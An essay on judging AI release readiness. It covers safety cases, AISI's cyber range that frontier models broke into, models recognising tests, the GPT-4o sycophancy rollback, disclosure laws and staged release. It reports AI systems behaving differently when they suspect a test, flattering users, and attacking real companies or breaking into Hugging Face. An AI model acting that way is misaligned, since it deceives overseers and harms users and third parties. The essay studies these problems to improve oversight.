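Every number comes from the evidence for a ticked item on the checklist. But the five-hour figure leaves out the two planted attacks that staff never noticed, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The checklist would not show this gap, because "detection rehearsed" would already be ticked. The makers could add an automatic cut-off after 100 suspicious summaries or make a weaker claim.

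The argument depends most on evidence that the mail server enforces the limit. If it doesn't, an attacker with many accounts could send far more, and the calculation would be worthless. A good reviewer attacks a safety case the way a red team attacks a product, by looking for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea well before release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

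Safety cases have failed in aviation too. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up its safety case between 2002 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". People who already believe a conclusion can write a long argument for it without checking much. For most products, a checklist with a one-page argument is probably enough, as long as its readers include someone who would be happy to see the argument fail.

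### Failures that nobody listed

Zero Energy, the practice company network on which AISI tested both Astra models, shows that a careful design review can miss a weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) says that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. Earlier practice networks contained a weakness planted for the models to find. The builders of Zero Energy planted none, but some route remained after experts had reviewed the design.

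GPT-6.2 Astra still gained administrator control of the research department's systems, which was its goal, in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the successes to attack paths that nobody had placed intentionally. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

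AISI unintentionally gave the models some help. A mistake in the router's settings let them pose as machines already inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences. This makes the result a weaker measure of the models' skill, but a better example of what a checklist can miss. Someone could honestly have ticked "architecture reviewed by experts" despite the mistake, because a design review can't reveal errors in how the network was set up.

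Other conditions also favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, one standard Windows protection was off, and no security staff were watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might have given competent security staff time to notice. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might have got further with more time or better tools.

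A readiness checklist can't name unknown failures, but it can require an open-ended search for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' published frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Such searches are becoming cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per successful run, so a company could run a hundred similar attacks on a copy of its own network for roughly $17,000. It would need permission to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which Thesis9 says OpenAI offers to approved security users. Even if the search finds nothing, the limits on permissions and the rehearsed response still matter.

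### Models that recognise tests

A test is meant to show what a model will do in use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now old, and newer ones seem to be better at it. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports a further increase in signs of this awareness.

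A model that can recognise tests may look safer as it becomes more dangerous. Suppose two versions of a model never misbehave when they recognise a test. The old version recognises 40% of tests and misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, so testers measure a rate of 1.2%. The new version recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers measure 0.2% and report a sixfold improvement, although the rate in real use has doubled.

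Tests can also overstate how often a model will misbehave. Some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies after wrongly concluding that they were in a simulation, and a model that behaves recklessly in an obvious simulation might be more careful elsewhere. So testers can't simply add a safety margin to the measured rate, because they may not know whether it is too high or too low.

The best way to keep a model from recognising tests is to build them from real use. Developers can have a new model answer past conversations from users who agreed to this, as OpenAI does, or run it on live traffic without letting it act. These tests give the model much less to recognise. They work well for finding everyday failures, but tests of rare and dangerous situations still have to be staged.

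Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A result like this shows that part of the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test, though suppressing one pattern may disturb others. A release document should at least report how often the model mentioned being tested, and note that a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

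### Changes after sign-off

An approval covers one version of a product, for one set of users, against the attackers active at the time. If the makers of the email assistant let it read shared calendars in March, an approval from January doesn't cover attacks through calendar invitations. When a hospital starts using a consumer product, the product has new users with more to lose, even if its code hasn't changed.

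Attackers change fastest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, and in that time the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A network that was too expensive to attack in September might have been worth attacking in November. Defenders can use the same tools, but a company that last tested in September won't have tested with the newer ones.

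Some developers already set conditions for revisiting their safety documents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider updating the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is a long time by the standard of Zero Energy, so the requirement to revise after such changes probably matters more than the six-month review.

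Some products change daily, so repeating every test after every change would be impractical. A company can sort changes in advance by how much retesting they need. A reworded button needs none, while a retrained filter needs to be tested again on the stored attacks and ordinary traffic. A new tool, data source or group of users should suspend the approval until someone has revised the threat model. The control team should do the sorting, because engineers who want to ship are tempted to call every change minor.

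### When the numbers look good and the testers don't like it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that the usual tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so there was only the testers' impression to weigh against the figures. OpenAI launched the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

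Users' approval was also a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial and the training may therefore have shared a bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

Experienced people have vague doubts about almost every release, and a company that stopped for all of them would never ship anything. A written doubt from a tester should instead delay the release briefly, perhaps by two days, while somebody tries to turn it into a test. Testers could have done this for sycophancy without much difficulty, by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plan and comparing the replies. If the doubt remains and nobody can measure it, the accountable person should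 have to answer it in writing. OpenAI changed its process in this direction, promising to weigh testers' impressions alongside measurements and to block launches over behaviour problems.

The episode is also a good reason to test rollback. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and fully restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

Commercial pressure can affect the rules as well as their application. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is a case for this, since holding back a well-guarded model achieves less when an unguarded one is already available. But it means that the most careless company can lower the standard for everyone else. A developer that uses such a clause should publish what it changed, and why, before it releases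 the model.

### What developers must publish

Published rules of this kind are recent. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government released before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later. The paper counts twelve companies with published policies.

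California made the practice law with SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they identify dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased models, and review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law doesn't set the standard a model must meet before release.

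Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident covers certain thefts and losses of control that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might not qualify.

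New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer recognises what has happened. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May but didn't connect their tests with the Hugging Face break-in until late July.

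OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to match the California law and the European code. The company still bases its own practice on its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI notes that its internal rules may define catastrophic risk differently and don't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anyone who wants to know what would stop a release therefore has to read both.

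Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

The companies' weakest areas bear directly on the release decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who could veto a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

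These grades measure only what companies have promised in writing. A company may do much more or much less than that, and several have since revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could discourage better frameworks, because a company's lawyers may well prefer a phrase like "as appropriate" to a number that somebody could check.

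### Releasing in stages

Some evidence is available only once real people use a product, and a staged release collects that evidence while few people are exposed. A good example is a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

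| Patients | What the physician does | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | How often a doctor disagrees, at little risk to the patient |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Whether the AI still does well when nobody catches its errors first |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Whether its performance changes over time |

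Before release, Nolla could test its AI on past cases or on actors. These tests would miss much of what goes wrong in practice, such as a patient who sends a blurred photograph, forgets to mention a pregnancy or uses the cream five times a day. The pilot's great advantage over a checklist is that it can reveal these problems even if nobody predicted them.

The number of patients limits which errors are likely to be found. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 200, the chance of seeing at least one case would be about 39% among the first 100 patients and 92% among the first 500. For an error that affects one in 5,000, the chance among the first 500 is only about 10%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the short list of treatments limits the harm from an error, but 500 patients would be far too few for a medicine that can kill.

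The reviewing physician can also make mistakes. A doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully. Nolla could test for this by inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions during the first stage, when the doctor's approval is still required and staff can intercept any that get through. It would also be better to base the move between stages on results rather than on the number of patients alone. For example, the first stage could continue until 100 consecutive prescriptions had needed no serious correction.

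Staged release works less well against attackers. Few criminals will target a pilot of 100 acne patients, and one who finds a weakness may save it until the product has a million users. A first month without incidents is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes but not about attacks, so the red team has to keep attacking at every stage. Companies can also stage access by type of user, as OpenAI does by reserving its more permissive hacking model for approved security staff.

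Staged release depends on being able to reverse a stage. Utah can stop the pilot, and OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, because people will keep the copies they have downloaded. It can still let a small group use the model through its own servers first, but publishing the weights is permanent, so that decision needs stronger evidence.
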